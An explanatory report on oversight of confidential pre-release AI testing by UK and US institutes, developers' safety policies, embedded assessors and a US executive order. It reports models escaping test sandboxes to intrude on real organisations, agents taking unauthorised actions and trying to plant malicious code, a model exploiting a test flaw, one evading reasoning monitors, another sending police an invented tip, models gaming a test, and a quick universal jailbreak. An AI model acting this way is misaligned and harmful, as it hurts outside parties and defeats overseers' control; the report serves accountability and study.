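# Oversight of confidential AI testing before release: internal controls, executive assurance and legislation

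## What confidential pre-deployment testing is and what holding it to account would require

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards before release. Most of the effort goes into frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Testers look in particular for skill at breaking into computer systems, knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, and a tendency to act outside instructions. Developers test their own models. They also give access to outside evaluators and, since the end of 2023, to government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute).

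Much of this testing is confidential because it involves sensitive information. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI's October 2024 description of its working methods, lists two kinds: commercial information about unreleased models, and knowledge of how to misuse a model or remove its safeguards. As a result, the public, and often the legislature, may not know which models were tested, by what criteria, with what results, or what anyone did about them.

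### Bletchley Park and the two institutes

Before November 2023, AI companies did most pre-deployment testing themselves. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and nobody outside them could verify the results.

On 2 November 2023, at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed on a statement about testing, which the British chair published as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Developers remained responsible for designing and running safety tests, and governments accepted a growing role in making sure that external evaluations happen before and after deployment. Governments also planned to share outcomes with other countries where a model would be used,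 if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". The statement does not provide for reporting results to a legislature. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that the statement was non-binding and that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said governments should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework".

AISI opened the same day. In its founding paper, which the secretary of state presented to Parliament, the UK government gave itself a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI systems. According to the paper, AISI is not a regulator, does not designate any system "safe", and takes no responsibility for release decisions. It depends on companies choosing to give it access. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* traces the American counterpart to an announcement by Vice President Kamala Harris on 1 November, in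 the same week.

The publications list of the UK's AISI shows that it had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, signed a partnership with its US counterpart that April, and published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 by the end of the year. US testing has since grown, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to its parent agency NIST in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. None of this gave AISI a right to test. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI examine it first, according to Ticong (2026), *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, which cites the Financial Times.

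### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation by a government institute begins with an agreement on access. In Britain these agreements are voluntary. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced in May 2026, allow testing in classified environments and let evaluators from other parts of government take part. The announcement describes the agreements' purpose but does not include their text. AISI keeps the evaluation secret from the start. Staff use one code name for the company and another for the exercise, and only people on a named list get access.

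The developer then supplies a model, and what testing can show depends heavily on which version it supplies. AISI asks for both the version meant for the public and a "helpful-only" version, which complies with requests that the public version would refuse. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further. A tester who sees only refusals learns something about the safeguards but very little about what the model could do if someone bypassed them. Because the finished model may arrive only shortly before launch, AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that is similar enough, though it concedes that how to define "similar enough" is an open scientific question. A claim that an institute tested a model before release may therefore rest partly on tests of a slightly different model.

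By the time the model arrives, AISI has already written and approved its test plan, including a draft of the report. The tests come in tiers:

- Light testing is automated. The model answers sets of questions and attempts tasks in a simulated environment. The runs take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- Standard testing follows if the light tests suggest a jump in a worrying area. Staff hand-craft ways of drawing out the model's abilities and look for new methods of attack, over one to two weeks.
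- Elevated testing takes several weeks. Experts probe the model at length, and there may be an "uplift" study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

AISI presented this in 2024 as the arrangement it was working towards. It acknowledged that a light test can miss something, in which case the heavier tests never start.

Next the institute reports to the developer, ideally while there is still time to change the safeguards. For example, AISI's testers needed six hours to develop a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from spring 2026. The technique got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated the safeguards in response, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the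 final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Under these voluntary arrangements, the developer decides whether to release a model. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety policy, and released it on 3 September 2026 with stronger protections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these protections. By contrast, in April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its large jump in capabilities, and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

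The public learns about this testing mainly from the system card, a technical report in which the developer describes the model and its testing. The institutes also publish some findings, such as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Outsiders can review the cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared several companies' cards for transparency and verifiability but did not set out to test the models.

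### Three kinds of tester

The developer knows the model best and can run tests that nobody else easily could. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with the new model to see how often it misbehaved. But the developer also has the most to gain from a release.

A contracted evaluator has specialist expertise and works on terms it agrees with the developer. For Astra, OpenAI used SecureBio for biology, Irregular for cybersecurity, and Gray Swan for attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. Gray Swan estimated that such an attack would succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for the previous model. OpenAI, Gray Swan's customer, reported that estimate in the system card.

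A government institute such as AISI has no product to sell and can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and hostile states, so the UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions. But a government tester can also make mistakes, and it has to answer for its own conduct. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Ticong reports 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs; in one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had switched on internet access and switched off the provider's cyber safeguards.

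### Five things that may be secret or open

People who argue about whether testing is "secret" are often talking about different things. At least five can be open or closed separately.

- The rules and criteria. OpenAI publishes its Critical threshold for cyber: one way to meet it is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems with no human help. The US government has not published the criteria that bring a model within the White House framework, its voluntary scheme of summer 2026 for reviewing advanced models before release.
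- The participants and models. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations includes models that were still unreleased, and its announcement does not name them. British ministers have at times refused to name tested models, although AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed to a parliamentary committee chair that the institute had tested Astra before release, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported.
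- The test content. AISI gives away Inspect, the software on which it runs its tests, but does not want to reveal its full methods even to the developers whose models it examines.
- The results. These can be public while something else stays hidden. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it, and credited the observation to "a partner".
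- The decision that followed, including what the developer changed and whether anyone checked the change.

### What it means to be accountable

Whether the institutes provide "publicly accountable evaluations" depends on what "accountable" means. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, deliberately defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct and justify it. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

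Under this definition, the actor has to feel obliged to give an account, so a company that simply chooses what to say and to whom is not being held to account. Bovens does, however, count informal obligations and self-imposed ones, such as voluntary audits. Consequences need only be possible, and can include a fine, a veto, a call for a minister's resignation or damaging publicity. The forum does not have to impose them itself. For example, an auditor who cannot punish anyone can report to a parliament that can. Transparency alone is not enough, because publishing information does not mean that any particular body will scrutinise it. A system card can therefore give a forum useful evidence, but cannot replace the forum.

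Bovens also describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. Testing GPT-5.5 raised this problem. OpenAI wrote the safeguards and the fix, while AISI found the fault and could not confirm that the fix worked. A forum that questioned only one of them would get an incomplete account.

The harm secrecy does depends on what is kept secret. A committee that does not know the criteria cannot tell a good result from a bad one, and it cannot ask about models it does not know were tested. Hiding the exact test questions seems to do less harm, since a committee can usually, but not always, judge whether a developer acted on an alarming result without reading them. OpenAI used to test whether its models could identify the protein that would bind to a target from among five candidates, without telling them that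 only one would. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some interim versions had worked this out from a variable name in the test software, which was one of its reasons for retiring the test. Astra scored 0.0%, against a warning threshold of 30%. Someone told only that the model was below the threshold would not have learned about the flaw in the test.

### Why an assurance is only part of an account

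Executive assurance means that ministers, a president's office or officials say testing is sound instead of providing the underlying evidence. In October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was conducting "rigorous evaluations" of the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that the announcement did not name all the models.

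A statement like this meets some of Bovens's requirements. It gives Parliament a little information and a named person to question, and the minister can face political consequences if the assurance turns out to be false. That makes it worth more than a company's press release. Members of Parliament can use it to decide whether they trust the minister, but not to make an informed judgement of the testing. They cannot tell from it whether AISI ran the light tests or the elevated ones, which version of the model it tested, what it found, or whether Google changed anything as a result.

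### Three choices of forum

The three approaches to oversight differ mainly in who would receive a fuller account of the testing.

Under internal controls, the forum is either part of the organisation or invited in by it. It may be a board committee, an internal audit team or an embedded assessor (an outside evaluator with access similar to an employee's). Such a forum can see a great deal, but its power to act on what it sees depends largely on the organisation it is checking.

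With executive assurance, ministers or officials are the forum. They see evidence that others do not, then vouch for the testing to everyone else. The developer may well be accountable to the government, but it is harder to say whether the government is accountable to anyone for how it used that evidence.

Under a statutory regime, an act of the legislature sets out the duties, powers, secrecy rules and reporting requirements. The forum can then be a regulator, a court, an auditor or a legislative committee. Legislatures can already ask questions through hearings, audits and budgets without such an act, but a statute can make it mandatory to produce the evidence requested.

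The three can be combined. A law might require a company to keep internal controls and send their findings to a regulator, and an institute inside the executive can answer through its minister to a select committee, one of the UK Parliament's cross-party scrutiny committees. Combining them creates what Bovens calls the "problem of many eyes", in which several forums want different information and judge it by different standards. A company's board may be satisfied by a test that a national security official finds too narrow, and neither may have asked what a legislator wants to know. In any combination, the developer's own controls operate first, because the developer has the model before anyone else.

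## The case for internal controls and invited outside reviewers

The developer's early access to the model is also the best argument for relying on its own controls. Its staff can see the partly trained versions of a model, the training data and the logs. They can read a worrying transcript the same day without negotiating access, and involving fewer outsiders reduces the risk of a leak. If the results are bad, the company can stop the release immediately, while a regulator would first need the evidence and a legal power to act on it.

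Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that holding back Claude Mythos Preview probably used up a significant part of Anthropic's lead of several months, but gave many companies time to secure their systems. In a reply to a critic, which the AI blogger thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger cyber safeguards.

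Amodei describes such sacrifices as part of a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard for its competitors. The strategy works best if Anthropic stays at the frontier, which limits how often it can hold a model back.

### Thresholds, vetoes and auditors

In a safety policy, a company commits in advance to what it will do when a model reaches a given level of capability. In November 2026, OpenAI applied its policy to GPT-6.2 Astra and determined that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the High threshold for biology and chemistry and, for the first time in a model it released, the High threshold for AI self-improvement. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also disclosed that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some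 tests. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model. The policy led OpenAI to make and publish a finding, but OpenAI still decided for itself how much protection was enough.

Anthropic's policy relies more on argument. Under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Big advances in capability need approval from a senior officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that "the central principle is trust", since Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was replying to, objected that this version abandons an earlier commitment to slow down or stop if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risk.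 Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility.

Anthropic used some of that flexibility in August 2026, when it updated two thresholds in its *Risk Report* (2026), one for AI that automates AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to a Russian-language news report, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the weapons threshold used to cover models that significantly help attackers and now covers only those that functionally replace scarce human expertise. The old threshold may well have been poorly chosen, but Anthropic changed it when it already knew a lot about what its models could do, and it didn't need a regulator's agreement.

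Thresholds also depend on good tests. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to show much. Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

The people who can block a release mostly learn about its risks from the people whose work they are judging. In 2024 OpenAI gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. That authority is useful only if someone tells the committee about the concerns. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so when the report came out.

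AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed a remedy from ordinary corporate practice in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). Many large companies organise their controls in three lines. The first is the staff who do the work, here the people who build and test models. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing what the company thinks they are, and reports to the board instead of to senior management. Schuett argues that auditors could find ineffective risk practices, give the board a more accurate picture and be a point of contact for whistleblowers. Schuett concedes that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices.

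Anthropic has since disclosed a failure that an auditor might have caught. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons were not working on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this affected 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for Anthropic's own staff had turned off both the filters and the logging, so the usual monitoring had no logs to check. The risk report Anthropic published in February 2026, while the filters were still off, did not consider these platforms as a source of risk.

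After discovering the problem, Anthropic used one of its models to search the conversations and found 1,197 suspicious transcripts, 757 of them from its own teams. It found no clear malicious use, but acknowledged that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. An auditor who asked for proof that the filters ran on every route to the models, and did not accept the absence of alerts as proof, would have had a fair chance of finding the gap sooner.

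Staff often know about such problems first, and they need to be able to tell someone who is not responsible for the release. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They asked for an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for an end to contracts that forbid criticism. Companies can grant both requests without a change in the law, but they can also reverse them later, which is one reason for the whistleblower bills now proposed.

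### Assessors inside the building

Outside evaluators have tested models before release for years. OpenAI says it began supporting independent evaluations of early model versions with the launch of GPT-4. But an evaluator who receives only a model cannot see how the company trained it or how it behaved when staff used it internally. Embedded assessors are meant to examine both.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They have company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture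 of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of architectural details because evaluators may also work with its competitors, though it generally tries to share these details after an internal review when the case is strong enough. For the same reason, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

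METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what was redacted. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect.

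Most of Anthropic's evaluators have weaker rights than METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish, so Anthropic can delay or suppress their findings. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier.

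Anthropic initially sought different terms. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. They were concerned about trade secrets, and this is a real concern because the details a company most wants to protect can be the ones that matter most for judging a model's risks. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations.

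OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe the separate task each was given.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Scope and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; only agreed models, periods and questions |
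| METR | Dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and whether OpenAI's systems can recognise such behaviour | METR has latitude over what to investigate in the first assessment; the scope of the second was still under discussion |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are sufficient, and in 2027 how OpenAI uses the results to decide on release | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
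| Goodfire | Training runs, using tools that inspect a model's internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish |

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. It will write two reports, which will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports.

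Apollo draws its own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact the confidential evidence behind them. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes a rule that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employee interviews unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can also request delays in publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

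These terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes this criticism at length and adds that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessing teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. Still, OpenAI chose these four voluntarily, and thezvi, who is critical of the terms, considers all of them credible.

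The terms have also improved quickly. In an earlier pilot, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher into OpenAI. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The later agreements at least let readers know that something has been left out.

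Inviting outside reviewers carries some of the risk that companies worry about. METR's *Updates* record two security incidents at METR earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models in one and systematically probed METR's public infrastructure in the other. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

Another possible weakness is that evaluators who depend on a developer's fees have reason to soften their criticism. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and Anthropic's stated conditions bar evaluators from holding shares in the company or depending on it financially. Even with such funding and rules, developers still choose which evaluators to invite.

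### METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is the most informative test of this kind of review so far. The work began before METR had its desks at Anthropic. It examined one claim, that as of July 2026 the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing ends their developers did not intend) in Anthropic's models was low. Anthropic had raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" since February.

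Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities that they could be hiding, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that undetected severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It adds that if something does go wrong, monitoring and restrictions on what models can do would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also listed several ways this argument could fail. For example, models might recognise tests more often than it believes, in which case good behaviour in a test would be weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

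The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public version, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback without altering any conclusion.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. It agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

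If limited capability is the main reason the risk is low, that conclusion gets weaker with each stronger model. By the time METR published its review on 20 October, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which came after the period the report covers.

Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold these examples, but someone who read only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring.

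Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to assess the honesty of a report about the model. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, the model's review called the report mostly candid but said that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. A model's review of a report about itself would be weak evidence on its own, but METR's findings were similar.

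METR had reviewed the company's reports several times before. The practice began with a trial in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and one by METR. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe enabled by sabotage from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence Anthropic did not have when it was deciding on the release.

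In May, METR (2026) said publicly that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report in response. So an invited reviewer can publicly criticise the company that invited it and prompt a change.

By November METR had much deeper access and disagreed on something more consequential. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed this view, along with METR's analysis of what might slow further acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR used its right to disclose that the redactions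 mattered. Outsiders therefore know that METR and Anthropic may disagree about a threshold, but cannot fully check who is right.

### Two companies find intrusions in their own tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. After escaping, they reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

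Anthropic then searched its own records, scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. In three cases, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of an outside organisation, a different one each time. Anthropic published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

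In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, dating from January, that the scan had missed. It was in a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first automated pass flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. All four had happened in tests built by one outside partner. The model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left it with internet access. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

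On a favourable reading, internal controls worked as their defenders expect. Within nine days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had searched records that no outside inspector could have obtained and read in that time, and had published embarrassing results. No government institute had the transcripts. When the company found that its search was incomplete, it said so and searched again on a far larger scale. In October it reported further, less serious cases. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) recounts one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder during a demonstration task. The police system treated the tip as spam. Anthropic restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked.

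The same dates also suggest that complete records are of limited use until someone has a reason to read them, and that expecting an outside reviewer can provide one. The fourth intrusion had been in Anthropic's records since January, but nobody found it for about seven months. Anthropic began its search because another company had announced an incident, and it found the last case because it was preparing files for an outsider. OpenAI's disclosure involved a victim that could have gone public itself. At least in the most serious cases, neither company's routine checks led to disclosure without some outside prompt. This does not mean that the companies would have hidden the incidents.

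Companies also have discretion over how they explain an incident. Anthropic wrote to the US Congress that its intrusions were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Members of Congress had no transcripts to check this explanation against. Anthropic later walked back the letter. Calvin included it in the list of criticisms that Amodei answered, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better.

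OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face incident. It initially gave two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit two days on site, then allowed two more visits, for a total of six days. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. They stated these limits when they published their findings. Six days is very little for an incident involving hundreds of agents, and the investigators could not insist on more.

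In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control", and blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has tested those claims yet. If the case proceeds, the state may be able to demand records, which none of the invited assessors can do.

### Commercial pressure

Some former safety staff make a related complaint without accusing anyone of hiding results. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes all frontier companies to invest too little in safety, because falling behind would do them too much harm. Benton attributes Anthropic's better record on incidents partly to luck. Benton writes from experience on the safety team, but was about to join METR and so has a stake in outside evaluation.

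David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in protest in autumn 2026. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson agreed with other departing staff that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", and argued that the problem lay deeper than particular rules or laws, in the companies' culture. Robinson was the lead writer of the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which is among the more detailed public accounts of testing that any developer has produced, and still did not think OpenAI was being careful enough.

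## The case for executive assurance and the United States framework

The case for executive assurance is that the US executive branch has power over AI companies, secret intelligence to compare test results with, cleared staff, and classified sites for testing. An evaluator that a company invites in has no power over the company and usually has no secret intelligence. The Trump administration built a system around the executive branch's advantages in the summer of 2026.

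### Reasons to leave it to officials

Secrecy is easiest to defend for tests of hacking ability, because a detailed test could help an adversary build a better hacking model. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* accepts this point while criticising how much else the administration keeps confidential. Officials claim wider discretion. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson as saying that even if material is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

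Officials can also act within days. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted an Anthropic model three days after its launch, whereas Congress would probably have taken months to pass a law. A voluntary scheme needs no new law. The James Madison Institute made this argument in May, when it suggested that companies share models with CAISI a few weeks before release so the government could identify threats and respond through existing channels. It feared that a mandatory checkpoint would "inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration.

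Some supporters of stricter regulation also saw promise in the government's approach. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a government benchmark that can detect dangerous abilities is a better basis for review than the amount of computing power used in training, which President Biden's 2023 order relied on heavily. Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to what a model can do.

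President Trump made a simpler case in September, when he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV.

### From CAISI's agreements to the June order

The administration already had a working arrangement for testing models. OpenAI and Anthropic had given the Commerce Department's institute, now called CAISI, access to their models since 2024, and by May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements too. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, published by Axios, reported that the two older agreements had also been updated. According to NIST, developers frequently gave CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, and experts from several agencies gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Industry seemed content with this arrangement. The Business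 Software Alliance, a trade group, told Nextgov/FCW for *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* that CAISI was the right place for such work.

But Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities had already led the White House to consider a larger role for the security agencies. In late May it postponed signing an executive order at short notice. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the order that Trump signed on 2 June as nearly identical. The main change was to how long the government could have a model to itself. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft allowed 90 days and the signed order allows 30, while some in industry had wanted 14.

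The order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines the threshold at which a model is covered.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
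3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The text counts the 30 days back from the planned release to the other trusted partners, although news reports usually describe the provision as access up to 30 days before release. The text sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does, so a developer that follows every step could wait much longer than a month before releasing it publicly.

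The threshold also covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or one that evades its developer's monitoring, would not qualify on those grounds. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that any such trigger, published or classified, should serve only as a first screen, alongside tests for other dangerous capabilities, checks for important changes after training, and incident reports.

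Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. OpenAI promised early access within days, and Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right". Anthropic also welcomed it. Lawfare suggested that companies embraced an order that could not compel them partly because the terms did not exist yet and companies could still influence them.

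The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House (2026) launched in July under the name GOLD EAGLE. It is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real, and distribute patches in order of urgency. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The clearinghouse complements the other part of the order because, if a new model is about to make flaws much easier to find, defenders need to find and fix as many as they can before attackers have it.

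Companies that share security flaws have to trust the government too. American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* notes that the Treasury had promised banks it would keep their security scan results private and away from regulators, which is hard to reconcile with a clearinghouse meant to share findings across government. A lawyer who advises financial firms told the publication that the biggest risk was handing over sensitive flaws without knowing who would see them.

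### CAISI stops publishing

About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. They also told it to take down the May announcement of its new agreements. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, attributes both instructions to people familiar with the matter. CAISI, the most important civilian tester, kept testing models but for a time could not publish the results.

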